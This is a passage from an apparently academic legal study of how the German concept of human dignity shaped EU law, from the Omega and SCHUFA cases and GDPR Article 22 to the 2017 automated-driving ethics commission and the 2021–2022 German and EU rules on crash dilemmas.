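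The Court accepted that it had to protect a fundamental right to human dignity, but rejected the complaint. It reasoned that a patent covers only the result of a technical process and gives no one a claim to a gene as it occurs in the human body. The directive also barred patents on processes for cloning human beings or changing the human germ line, and on industrial or commercial uses of embryos. The Court concluded that these limits were strict enough to keep the human body unavailable and inalienable.

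The reasoning partly resembles the German approach. The Court asked whether the directive kept patents out of a protected area, and did not weigh dignity against the benefits of new medicines. But it did not define a violation of dignity in general, and it answered the Dutch government mostly by citing the directive's own safeguards.

### The laser game in Bonn

Three years later the Court of Justice had to decide how to treat the German guarantee of dignity itself. Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law* uses the case, C-36/02, as an exercise in which students look for arguments on both sides before reading the Court's answer. In 1994 the company Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser guns shaped like sub-machine guns. When the police authority asked beforehand how the game worked, Omega said that players would hit only fixed sensors in the corridors. The authority then noticed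 sensors on the players' jackets too. It banned games in which people fired at human targets and so "played at killing", and set a fine of 10,000 marks for each game played in breach of the ban.

Omega lost in two German courts and appealed to the Federal Administrative Court. By then it was using equipment from Pulsar, a British firm that sold the same game lawfully in the United Kingdom. Omega could therefore argue that the ban restricted the freedom to provide services between member states.

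The Federal Administrative Court thought that the game violated Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, for a very different reason from those in the aircraft case. It accepted that the players did not degrade their opponents, but held that a game can also infringe dignity by awakening or strengthening an attitude that denies other people's right to respect, and that nobody can waive dignity for the sake of entertainment. No identifiable person suffered anything, and everyone had paid to take part. This idea of dignity is much broader than the one that protects aircraft passengers from being shot down. It is also easier to challenge, because it depends on a guess about how games affect their players.

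French law also allowed authorities to ban entertainment on dignity grounds. In 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, let the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge ban "dwarf-tossing" in a nightclub, although the man whom customers threw had consented and earned his living that way. The court treated respect for dignity as a component of public order, and the Bonn police likewise treated the laser game as a public order matter.

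The Court of Justice upheld the German ban. It held that Union law seeks to ensure respect for dignity as a general principle, and that it did not matter that Germany gives dignity a special status as an independent right. A ban could be lawful even if other member states had different ideas about how to protect dignity. This resolved the German judges' main worry, which came from an earlier lottery case where the Court had referred to considerations common to all member states.

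The Federal Administrative Court had suggested that, because dignity is so fundamental, nobody needed to examine whether the ban was proportionate. The Court of Justice examined it anyway, asking whether the ban was necessary and whether a milder measure would have achieved the same protection. The ban passed because it covered only the version of the game with human targets, a point that Advocate General Christine Stix-Hackl had made in her opinion, according to the Court of Justice's summary. The examination was limited, because the Court accepted the German judges' view of what dignity required and did not ask for evidence that laser games make people less respectful.

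Omega therefore spread very little German doctrine to other member states. It let Germany keep its own doctrine, within limits that the Court of Justice supervises. Pulsar could still sell the game in Britain, and no other state had to change anything. Germany could act alone only because the Union had not regulated laser games. Where Union legislation fully settles what a product must do, a member state cannot rely on its constitution to ban a product that complies. A German rule for such products therefore has to become part of Union legislation, on which other governments vote.

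### Decisions made solely by machine

An older European limit on automated decisions comes from France. In 1974 *Le Monde* reported on SAFARI, a government project to link administrative files on everyone in France through a single identification number. The outcry led to a commission of inquiry and then to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Its first article provided that computing must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties. Its second article barred courts from basing decisions that involved an assessment of human conduct on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. It also barred public authorities and private bodies from basing such decisions solely on that processing.

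The French parliament passed this rule five years before the German census judgment. Germany already had data protection laws, beginning with one in the state of Hesse in 1970, but its first federal act, of 1977, contained no comparable rule. The European Commission's 1990 proposal for a data protection directive included a right not to be subject to an administrative or private decision based solely on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. This repeats the French provision almost phrase for phrase. The Commission explained that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It later added that officials might trust a computer's apparently objective result too much and give up their own responsibility.

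Matching wording is stronger evidence of borrowing here than it is for Article 1 of the Charter, because declarations of dignity were common in 1990, while hardly any country had a rule against decisions based solely on an automated profile. The directive became law in 1995, and Germany added the rule to its federal act in 2001 to comply. In this case the idea passed from French law into European law and then into German law.

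The 1995 directive dropped the stricter French provision for courts and allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It kept the directive's exceptions and added one for explicit consent. A company that relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

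For years it was easy to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The Court of Justice made that harder on 7 December 2023 in C-634/21, a case from Germany. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would escape the rule and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

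German commentators often justify Article 22 with the object formula, since a person whom a machine judges without a hearing looks very much like a mere object of a procedure. The justification is good, but it came after the rule. The Court explained the protection by pointing to the particular risks of profiling, including discrimination. The rule's exceptions also make it more like the German right to informational self-determination than like Article 1(1).

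### Two ethics papers

Dignity had a larger role in the advisory papers of the years just before the AI rules. In September 2015, during the GDPR negotiations, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent data protection authority for the Union's own institutions, published Opinion 4/2015 on data, dignity and technology. The opinion proposed that dignity "should be at the heart of a new digital ethics" to counter pervasive surveillance and unequal power. It counted treating a person as a tool for someone else's purposes as a violation of dignity. It also referred to the German right to informational self-determination and its basis in Articles 1 and 2 of the Basic Law. The opinion was not binding, but judged by what drafters say about their sources, this reference is better evidence of German influence than anything in the explanations to the Charter.

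De Hingh, in *Some Reflections on Dignity as an Alternative Legal Concept in Data Protection*, argues that the opinion reduced dignity to the empowerment of individuals who control their own data, and so barely departed from the GDPR. She prefers to use dignity as a constraint that applies whatever people agree to. She compares this to the rule against selling parts of the human body. A fair price and full information do not make the sale of a kidney acceptable, and she thinks the same may be true of trade in personal data. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a company paid Facebook users a dollar or two to take a personality quiz and harvested the profiles of up to 87 million people. De Hingh doubts that clearer consent forms would have made this acceptable.

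Her distinction also appears in the German cases. The census judgment gave people control over their data, while the ban on the laser game overrode what the players wanted. The Supervisor's opinion adopted the German idea of control but left out the limit that applies even when people consent. De Hingh's alternative raises a problem that she does not fully address. Someone has to decide which voluntary transactions are undignified, and the laserdrome case gives little reason to expect that they would decide carefully.

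The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, came closer to using dignity as a constraint. In March 2018 it published a statement on artificial intelligence, robotics and "autonomous" systems. It put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it held that only human beings can be autonomous in the ethical sense. Dignity is the first of the statement's nine principles. The Group inferred from it that there are limits to how algorithms may classify people, especially without their knowledge, and that the law should limit how far machines may pass for human beings. This second limit rests on a "relational" idea of dignity, under which people need to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, a requirement that no German judgment on dignity had imposed.

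The Group's chair, Christiane Woopen, had previously headed the German Ethics Council, and later in 2018 she became co-chair of Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Through her, ideas could have passed between the German and European bodies in either direction. The statement itself relied on the EU treaties and the Charter.

In *The ontological congruency in the EU's data protection and data processing legislation*, Grozdanovski calls dignity the "anchor" of the Union's rules on data processing and AI. This is a fair description of the ethics papers, but it fits the binding data law less well. Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention dignity, and the regulation mentions it only in Article 88, on employees' data.

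### How far the European meaning matches the German one

EU law most closely matches German dignity doctrine in its treatment of people in state custody. In 2016 the Court of Justice had to decide whether Germany could surrender suspects to Hungary and Romania, where the prisons were badly overcrowded. It held that the Charter's ban on inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute because it is closely linked to respect for human dignity, so no interest in prosecution can outweigh it. The Federal Constitutional Court had said the same about the bugging of bedrooms in 2004.

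Outside that area, EU law on dignity resembles the German doctrine less closely. The Court of Justice has no equivalent of the object formula. The Charter's general clause on limiting rights uses a proportionality test and makes no express exception for Article 1, although most commentators read one into it. The treaties contain no eternity clause, so the member states could in theory amend the guarantee if they all agreed. The Court of Justice has never had to rule on whether a state may kill some innocent people to save others, the question that gave the German doctrine its sharpest form.

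National courts can also interpret the Charter in their own way. Eurac Research's *The 1st of all EU-r rights* describes a Croatian case in which a lower court refused compensation to a twelve-year-old because he had not yet formed an idea of his own reputation and dignity. Croatia's Constitutional Court overturned the ruling, relying partly on Article 1 of the Charter. A German court would probably have reached the same result under the Basic Law, since German doctrine does not make dignity depend on a person's abilities.

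The Federal Constitutional Court does not assume that the German and EU guarantees of dignity will always provide the same protection. In December 2015 it stopped the extradition to Italy of a man whom a Florence court had sentenced in his absence to thirty years in prison, because it was unclear whether he would get a proper new hearing of the evidence. It found that Union law, correctly interpreted, required the same protection. But it added that German authorities may not apply Union law in a way that violates Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, and that it will check this itself.

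## The 2017 ethics commission on automated driving

An advisory body, rather than a court, applied German dignity doctrine to automated vehicles. In 2016 the federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an ethics commission, which first met on 30 September. According to Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), the commission's aims included clarifying how automated vehicles should behave in an accident and perhaps giving programmers guidelines. In June 2017 the transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, which sets out twenty ethical rules and discusses the reasons for them, including points on which the members still disagreed.

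### The members and their method

The commission had fourteen members. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a professor of constitutional law in Bonn and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. He had belonged to the court's Second Senate, so he took no part in the First Senate's 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft. The lawyers also included Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law in Würzburg; Dirk Heckmann, who also sat on Bavaria's constitutional court; and Kay Nehm, a former federal public prosecutor. Other members were a philosopher, a business ethicist, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and three experts on software, engineering and technology assessment. Daimler, Volkswagen, the motoring club ADAC and the federation of consumer organisations each had one member.

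The full commission met five times, tried out test vehicles from several manufacturers and divided its subject among five working groups. Hilgendorf led the group on unavoidable harm. In January 2017 the members questioned outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke about dilemma situations, in which every available manoeuvre hurts someone. acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017) reports that Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report in Berlin on 20 June. The president of acatech, an engineering academy, was a member of the commission.

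The commission's report cites the aircraft judgment and assesses crash programming against Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, so German influence at this step is hard to dispute. The report is much better evidence than the fact that a former constitutional judge chaired the commission, which shows only that the doctrine could have reached it. How the commission used the doctrine is less clear.

### Rules for staying out of dilemmas

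The commission focused on vehicles that can do all the driving themselves, either in defined conditions or everywhere. It admitted that no vehicle yet had the information to reliably predict how different crashes would affect people, so most of its rules aim to prevent crashes.

Rule 2 gives the protection of people priority over what the English version calls "all other utilitarian considerations". The German word, *Nützlichkeitserwägungen*, refers to usefulness in general, not to the moral theory. The same rule allows automated systems to be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. Rule 3 allows technically unavoidable risks if that balance is positive. This is ordinary risk regulation, because it compares total harm and accepts that new machines will kill some people if human drivers would have killed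 more.

Rule 5 requires designers to prevent critical situations. They can restrict vehicles to traffic the vehicles can handle, improve sensors and brakes, warn people in danger, or build some of the intelligence into the road. Vehicles should drive defensively and put vulnerable road users at as little risk as possible. The rule defines a dilemma as a situation in which a vehicle must cause one of two evils that cannot be weighed against each other, which assumes, as German doctrine does, that such evils exist.

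The commission's Rule 7 gives human life the highest priority, so programmers must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The commission recognized that damage to property can also hurt people, for instance if a road tanker spills its load or a large city loses its electricity. No program could cover every such case. The commission adopted the simple rule anyway, because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most accidents in most situations.

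Rule 8 concerns decisions between one life and another. The commission thought that nobody could standardise these decisions, or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question, because they depend on the situation and on the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved. It relied on a distinction in German criminal law between acting unlawfully and acting culpably. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court that considers the circumstances may find that the driver was not culpable. The commission held that a judgment made about one driver after the event does not easily become an instruction written in advance for every car. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) points out in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that a programmer decides long before the accident, without time pressure or emotional strain.

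The commission gives the example of a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or to risk killing the children. If a programmer chooses instead, someone else has decided about the driver's life, even if the choice is "correct", and the commission feared a paternalistic state that prescribed such choices. Christoph Lütge, the commission's business ethicist, discussed a similar case in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM. He said that programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as effectively as possible.

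Rule 6, which does not concern crashes, contains the wording closest to the object formula. In it, the commission calls a legal duty to use fully automated vehicles ethically questionable if it makes people submit to technological imperatives, and describes this as a prohibition on "degrading the subject to a mere network element". The formula was developed for people at the mercy of the state, but here it protects motorists who would rather drive themselves. The commission softened the consequence accordingly, calling the duty only "questionable".

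### The four commands in rule 9

Rule 9 applies once an accident has become unavoidable. Its four sentences differ a good deal in strength.

The commission's rule on unavoidable accidents strictly prohibits any distinction by personal characteristics, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. Lütge explained that because dignity is inviolable, nobody may program a car to hit the man with the walking frame if in doubt. Von Ungern-Sternberg agrees that the Basic Law rules out ranking people this way, but notes that other legal systems can reach the same result through bans on discrimination.

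Von Ungern-Sternberg also notes that in comparable crashes a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a driver of 70 is three times as likely to die as one of 20. A program that ignores these figures underestimates the danger to women and older people, but one that uses them will often steer towards men and the young. She accepts using the figures to predict injuries, but not to decide whose life deserves more protection. Rule 9 does not state this exception, and a strict reader could take the words "physical constitution" to rule it out.

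The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another. This prohibition owes more to the German reading of dignity than the ban on distinctions between people does. It could hardly rest on non-discrimination, since a program that only counts victims treats them all alike.

After these two prohibitions, the commission hesitantly allowed general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries, which it said "may be justifiable". Bundesregierung (2017), the covering paper the federal government sent to parliament with the report in August 2017, treated this permission as subject to the surrounding prohibitions, calling them narrow conditions. The paper also promised binding law on unavoidable accidents, but its list of principles for that law omitted the ban on offsetting.

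Finally, the commission said that those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not. Responsibility also mattered in the aircraft judgment, but a hijacker chooses to attack, while a passenger in an automated taxi has only ordered a ride. The commission did not define who counts as uninvolved. A pedestrian on the pavement presumably does, but it is less clear whether a cyclist in the next lane does.

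The commission also refused to require occupants to sacrifice themselves, and it held that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. Von Ungern-Sternberg is stricter with occupants. She argues that they have handed over the decision along with the driving, like passengers on a train, so she sees no reason to give them the leniency that criminal law shows a driver who kills to survive. Under the commission's rules, the car on the hillside must not drive off the cliff or swerve into a bystander, so it brakes in its lane and might still hit the children.

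### How the commission distinguished the aircraft judgment

Section 1.6 of the commission's report, which gives the reasons for rule 9, begins by adopting the aircraft judgment. The commission wrote that the modern constitutional state normally weighs interests and uses absolute prohibitions only in borderline cases, such as torturing people in custody. It considered sacrificing innocent people for other potential victims another such case, for the reasons the Court had given. The commission acknowledged that this position is controversial, citing Isensee, and said only that lawmakers "should" observe it, although the Court's ruling is based on a guarantee that no majority can amend.

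The commission then treated the programming of cars as a different case, because engineers who write a program in advance work with probabilities and nobody yet knows who will be hurt. It argued that programming to minimise the number of victims could therefore be justified without breaching Article 1(1) if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Such a program would have been in the interest even of the people it later killed, because it lowered their risk too before anyone could identify them. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who cannot be identified beforehand but is in everyone's interest because it lowers the risk of infection.

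This ex ante argument probably came from philosophy. The section cites, among other works, *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, a paper by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin on weighing potential victims in unavoidable crashes. The commission had questioned Nida-Rümelin in January. As von Ungern-Sternberg summarises the argument, a moral rule must serve the interests of everyone involved ex ante, and a rule that reduces deaths does so by lowering each person's risk of dying on the road. The argument depends on what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be among those sacrificed, a question the Constitutional Court had not considered in 2006.

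But not knowing who the victims will be cannot fully justify treating automated cars differently from hijacked planes. When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane either, and the Court still struck down the Act. Lütge told TUM that the plane contains real people whom we can identify. That is true when the minister gives the order to shoot, but a car's sensors have also detected particular people by the time it swerves.

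Other differences between the aircraft and car cases are more convincing. Shooting down an aircraft almost certainly kills everyone on board, while a manoeuvre on the road usually changes the odds. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that a power to shoot down aircraft curtails the right to life directly, whereas a rule for cars distributes the risks of driving to protect as many lives as possible. The state, she argues, has discretion in how it fulfils its duty to protect. Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law and legal ethics in Freiburg, however, argued in Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* that German lawmakers would have to follow the aircraft judgment in road dilemmas too.

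The commission's comparison with vaccination only partly supports its position. A vaccine is meant to protect the person who receives it, even if it ends up harming them. When a car steers towards one person to spare three, the manoeuvre does not benefit that person, who has benefited only from the general policy. Vaccines also carry more risk for some people than for others, so even the commission's own example does not reduce everyone's risk equally.

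Although the commission had left room for minimising the number of victims, it refused to infer that human lives can be offset against each other in an emergency, or that sacrificing one person to save several could be permissible. It classified every killing or serious injury of a person by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, described the individual as "sacrosanct" and rejected any duty to sacrifice oneself for others. It allowed that the answer might differ if several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible. In that case, it seemed reasonable to demand the option that would kill the fewest people. But the commission admitted that it had not finished this discussion satisfactorily or reached full agreement, and it recommended further study.

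### What "in equal measure" would require

An invented example shows how the condition works. Suppose a country has 100,000 people who travel only by car and 100,000 who only walk, and four people in each group die on the roads every year. Engineers propose three programs.

| Invented example | Deaths per 100,000 occupants | Deaths per 100,000 pedestrians | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 4 | 8 |
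| Program A | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Program B | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Program C | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Program A passes because everyone's yearly risk falls from 4 to 3 in 100,000. Program B saves just as many people, but it fails because it makes walking more dangerous than before. Nobody could honestly tell a pedestrian hit under Program B that the program had been in her interest. Yet Program B would satisfy the positive balance of risks in rule 2, which concerns only the overall result. The condition in section 1.6 therefore protects each person from being put at greater risk to make others safer, which a comparison of totals does not do.

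Read literally, "in equal measure" excludes Program C, because the occupants' risk falls by three times as much as the pedestrians'. But nobody is worse off under C than under A, and two more people survive each year. An argument from everyone's interest requires each person's risk to fall, but not by the same amount. That weaker condition fits the commission's reasoning better than "in equal measure" does.

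The result also depends on the point of comparison, which the commission did not specify. A careful automated car might lower almost everyone's risk compared with human drivers, and so pass whatever it does in rare dilemmas. But an instruction to minimise victims might increase the danger to people who usually travel alone, such as motorcyclists, compared with the same car without that instruction. Von Ungern-Sternberg regards it as chance whether someone is in the larger or the smaller group, which is more plausible for pedestrians at a crossing than for someone who rides a motorcycle to work every day.

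*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that software that minimises risk does not necessarily reduce it for every road user, because most published methods calculate risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective or assume that it is the same for everyone.

### The railway official and the tram driver

The commission also referred to older thought experiments about killing some people to save others. Kirchmair (2023) objects in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the commission confused cases that lawyers and philosophers had invented for different purposes.

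Lawyers discussed dilemmas involving unavoidable deaths decades before the 2017 commission. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a car that can no longer stop and will kill someone whether it goes straight on, left or right. He asked whether the law may punish the driver for steering, and answered "certainly not". In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a freight car that breaks loose on a steep mountain line and races towards a passenger train standing in a station. At the last minute, a railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers, as he had foreseen. Welzel argued that the official is not culpable.

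With this case, according to von Ungern-Sternberg, Welzel was in substance defending doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme and claimed after the war that by selecting some patients for death they had saved many others. German criminal lawyers now largely accept that such a conflict can excuse a killing, but they disagree about the railway official. Probably most of them would excuse him only if the people he killed were already in the same deadly danger as the people he saved, which the workers on the siding were not.

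Philippa Foot, a philosopher at Oxford, published her case in 1967 in an article about abortion. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men on one and one man on the other. Foot thought the driver may steer towards the one man, and her explanation was that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to help them. The driver will kill someone on either track, so two duties not to harm conflict, and the driver may choose the smaller harm. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who coined the name "trolley problem", later replaced the driver with a bystander who can switch the points. The bystander would not otherwise kill anyone, yet most people still think switching is acceptable, which is hard to explain on Foot's account.

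Kirchmair criticises the commission for writing that lawyers call such dilemmas the "trolley problem" and citing Welzel. He argues that Welzel asked whether to punish one person after the fact, while Foot and Thomson took the right answers for granted and looked for principles to explain them. Neither debate was about what a legislature should prescribe in advance for every vehicle.

The criticism is only partly fair. The phrase comes from the English translation. In the German text, which Bundesregierung reproduces, the same sentence refers to the *Weichensteller-Fall* (the case of the points operator), the usual German name for Welzel's example. In Rule 8, the commission also anticipates Kirchmair's main point by warning against turning verdicts on individual drivers into programs. But even in the original, the commission uses the German name and "trolley" interchangeably in section 1.6,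 so it is responsible for some of the confusion.

Keeping the cases apart would have helped the commission's argument. Foot's distinction is a stronger reason than ignorance of the victims' identity for treating cars differently from the hijacked plane. A state that shoots down an airliner kills people to help others whom someone else is threatening. An automated car that can no longer stop is itself the threat, like the tram, and will hit someone whichever way it goes.

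The rest of rule 9 closely matches the German debate about Welzel's case. The ban on sacrificing uninvolved people would protect the workers on the siding, and the question the commission left open concerns people who already share the same danger. Criminal law therefore seems to have shaped the rule's details at least as much as Article 1(1) did, which is plausible because a criminal lawyer led the working group.

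### Whether one program can obey the whole rule

If a car cannot stop in time and must hit either three people or one, a program that minimises victims steers towards the one. This looks very much like the offsetting that rule 9 forbids. The commission seems to condemn the manoeuvre but permit the program, which in this situation is only an instruction to perform that manoeuvre.

The commission's remarks on liability resolve part of the conflict, but not the question of which way a car should be programmed to turn. The commission compared collision avoidance systems to airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks. A company may therefore lawfully install a collision avoidance system even though each death it causes is legally a wrong.

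One could also read the permission as covering only people already in danger. The car could then choose among those in its path but could not turn towards a bystander. This reading would make rule 9 coherent, and the rule's last sentence supports it. But the commission admitted that it had no consensus on this very case, so its members cannot all have understood the rule this way.

Lütge's account suggests that the commission permitted counting victims more confidently than its text does. He told TUM that the commission had debated the question at length and concluded that one can justify reducing casualties. He added that severity matters as well as numbers, so a car that could merely graze several people should not fatally injure one person instead. Von Ungern-Sternberg describes the passage as wording that the members brought themselves to accept although they disagreed on this question,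 and Kirchmair likewise writes that they could not agree on a consistent explanation. The repeated "may" and "could" fit that description. Von Ungern-Sternberg herself thinks that the Basic Law allows a program to count victims or to choose at random, but requires neither.

The members had little reason to disagree about measures such as hard braking, lower speeds and a preference for injuries over deaths, and these may cover nearly everything that happens on real roads. Armin Grunwald, the commission's expert on technology assessment, told Science Media Center that trolley problems have no special importance, since driving schools do not prepare learners for them and learners still get licences. The comparison overlooks that a manufacturer decides in advance what its cars will do, even if they only brake and stay in lane, while nobody decides in advance what a learner will do in a split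 second. As von Ungern-Sternberg argues, letting events take their course is also a decision, and it harms people. If the law does not specify what a car should do when it must hit either three people or one, the manufacturer's program will still determine whom it hits.

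## From the commission's rules to German and EU vehicle law

In 2021 the German parliament turned part of the ethics commission's work into binding law. The Bundestag passed the Autonomous Driving Act on 20 May, and according to the Library of Congress it took effect on 28 July. The Act amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles on public roads in areas that the authorities have approved. A technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off from outside but does not have to watch it constantly.

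The government meant the Act as a stopgap until the Union harmonised the law. The bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), explains that European approval law still assumed that every vehicle had a driver, and that waiting for harmonisation would endanger Germany's lead in the technology. The government justified the more detailed ordinance of 2022 in the same way, in another paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag.

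### What the German Act kept and dropped

Section 1e(2) no. 2 of the amended Road Traffic Act requires an accident avoidance system that meets three conditions. It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must weigh their importance and give human life the highest priority. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it may not apply any "further weighting" by personal characteristics. The word "further" refers back to the weighting in the second condition, which ranks people above property.

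These conditions correspond to the commission's rules 2, 7 and 9. The Library of Congress reports that the bill's explanatory memorandum describes them as taking account of the commission's findings. This acknowledgement is strong, direct evidence of the commission's influence.

But parliament took over only one of the four commands in rule 9. It dropped the bans on offsetting victims against one another and on sacrificing uninvolved people. It also turned the cautious permission to reduce the number of injuries into a general duty to reduce harm, with no mention of numbers. Parliament probably left out the ban on offsetting deliberately, since the government had already omitted it in 2017 from its list of principles for a future law. Kirchmair suspects that the disagreement among the commission's members made parliament cautious.

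Parliament also reworded the prohibition it kept, replacing rule 9's ban on any *distinction* by personal characteristics with a ban on *weighting* by them. A car that detects a child and predicts that she will run into the road makes a distinction without giving her life more or less weight than an adult's. The Act therefore leaves more room than rule 9 for using personal characteristics to predict what people will do or how badly a crash would injure them.

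Dropping the ban on offsetting did not make offsetting lawful in Germany. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law directly binds the Federal Motor Transport Authority, the state agency that approves the vehicles, so one could argue that the agency may not approve a program that sacrifices one person to save three. Others could respond that the 2006 aircraft judgment concerned killing by the state, while here a private company's car hits someone. The Act does not settle this dispute.

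### The ordinance on people outside the vehicle

In June 2022, the federal transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) added detail with an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*. Under the ordinance, a vehicle that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's must not give those people's protection lower priority than the occupants'. This requirement is nicknamed the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety before that of pedestrians, for instance.

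This rule partly replaces the commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people. It covers more people, because it includes road users whom the commission might have counted as involved, such as a cyclist in the next lane, but it protects them less. Suppose a driverless minibus with five passengers can avoid a fatal collision with a lorry only by hitting a pedestrian on the pavement. The commission's Rule 9 forbids the manoeuvre. The ordinance can be read either to allow it or to forbid it. The manufacturer could argue that its program counts everyone equally and so saves five people rather than one. The pedestrian's family could reply that the program put the passengers' protection first, which the ordinance forbids.

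The ordinance also requires the vehicle to weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected (*Risikoabwägung*) and to brake or swerve accordingly. German lawyers use the word *Abwägung* for the balancing that they refuse to apply to dignity. The ordinance ties the weighing of risks to section 1e, so the car may not value anyone's life by their age or sex, though it may apparently consider how many people are in danger.

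### The European regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* followed on 5 August 2022, six weeks after the ordinance. It governs the type approval of automated driving systems, which must be officially certified as meeting technical requirements before anyone may sell vehicles equipped with them. The European Commission adopted it under powers from an earlier regulation, after a committee on motor vehicles had given its opinion, so the European Parliament never voted on the clauses about dilemmas. Those clauses are in Annex II, among rules on hazard lights and emergency stops.

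| Subject | Rule 9 (2017) | German law (2021 and 2022) | EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | No distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | No further weighting by personal characteristics (section 1e) | No weighting by personal characteristics (point 2.1.1.1) |
| Offsetting victims | Prohibited | No express rule | No express rule |
| Reducing harm | Programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm (section 1e) | The system must avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise risks (point 2.1.1) |
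| People outside the vehicle | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people | Their protection must not rank below the occupants' (ordinance) | Their protection must not rank below the occupants' (point 2.1.1.2) |

The German priority for human life also has a European counterpart in point 1.1.2 of the annex on ordinary driving. The European text therefore contains all three conditions of section 1e and the rule on outsiders. Neither the German nor the European text contains the ban on offsetting.

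The European Commission limited the regulation to fully automated vehicles and left those that still need a driver on standby to UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. The ban on weighting in Annex II therefore does not cover a car that steers itself on the motorway while its driver waits to take over, although such a car could face a similar choice.

### How strong the evidence of German influence is

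The recitals, in which the Commission gives its reasons, do not explain where the clauses on dilemmas came from and mention neither Germany nor dignity. The case for German influence therefore depends on the wording and on how the text could have reached Brussels. A drafting paper or a German submission that traced the clauses to section 1e would settle the matter.

The wording of point 2.1.1.1 is unusually good evidence that it was modelled on the German text. The phrase "unavoidable alternative risk to human life" is odd English, and someone writing the rule from scratch would more likely have described a crash in which the vehicle must endanger one person or another. But it closely follows the German *unvermeidbare alternative Gefährdung von Menschenleben*. The requirement that the system "shall not provide for" any weighting also follows the German *keine weitere Gewichtung vorsieht*.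 The ethics commission's English report is a less likely model, since it refers to "unavoidable accident situations" and to distinctions by "personal features".

The Commission also had few other models for such a rule. Kirchmair calls the German Act the first in the world to regulate these dilemmas. A general European principle against discrimination could explain why the Commission wanted the rule, but would hardly explain this phrasing.

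Germany also sent drafts to Brussels through official channels. It notified the Commission of its draft ordinance in 2021 and had to wait until 16 September to adopt it. The Commission therefore had German proposals on the same subject almost a year before it adopted its own rules.

Together, this evidence makes it very likely that point 2.1.1.1 derives from section 1e. It is less clear which side first wrote the rule on outsiders, because only six weeks separate the two final texts. If the draft Germany sent in 2021 already contained that rule, Germany was probably first again. Otherwise, German and EU officials may have worked it out together, or Germany may have taken it from the EU.

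Under point 2.1.2, which has no counterpart in section 1e, manufacturers are to take the vulnerability of road users into account when the vehicle avoids a collision or reduces its effects. A likelier source is *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the report of an independent expert group that advised the Commission. The group recommended that vehicles slow down or leave more space around people who suffer a disproportionate share of harm on the roads, such as cyclists, and suggested similar caution around young children and wheelchair users. This is in slight tension with point 2.1.1.1, since age and disability are personal characteristics. The two are compatible if extra caution applies while a crash is still avoidable and all lives count equally once it is not, but a vehicle may pass from one situation to the other within a fraction of a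 second.

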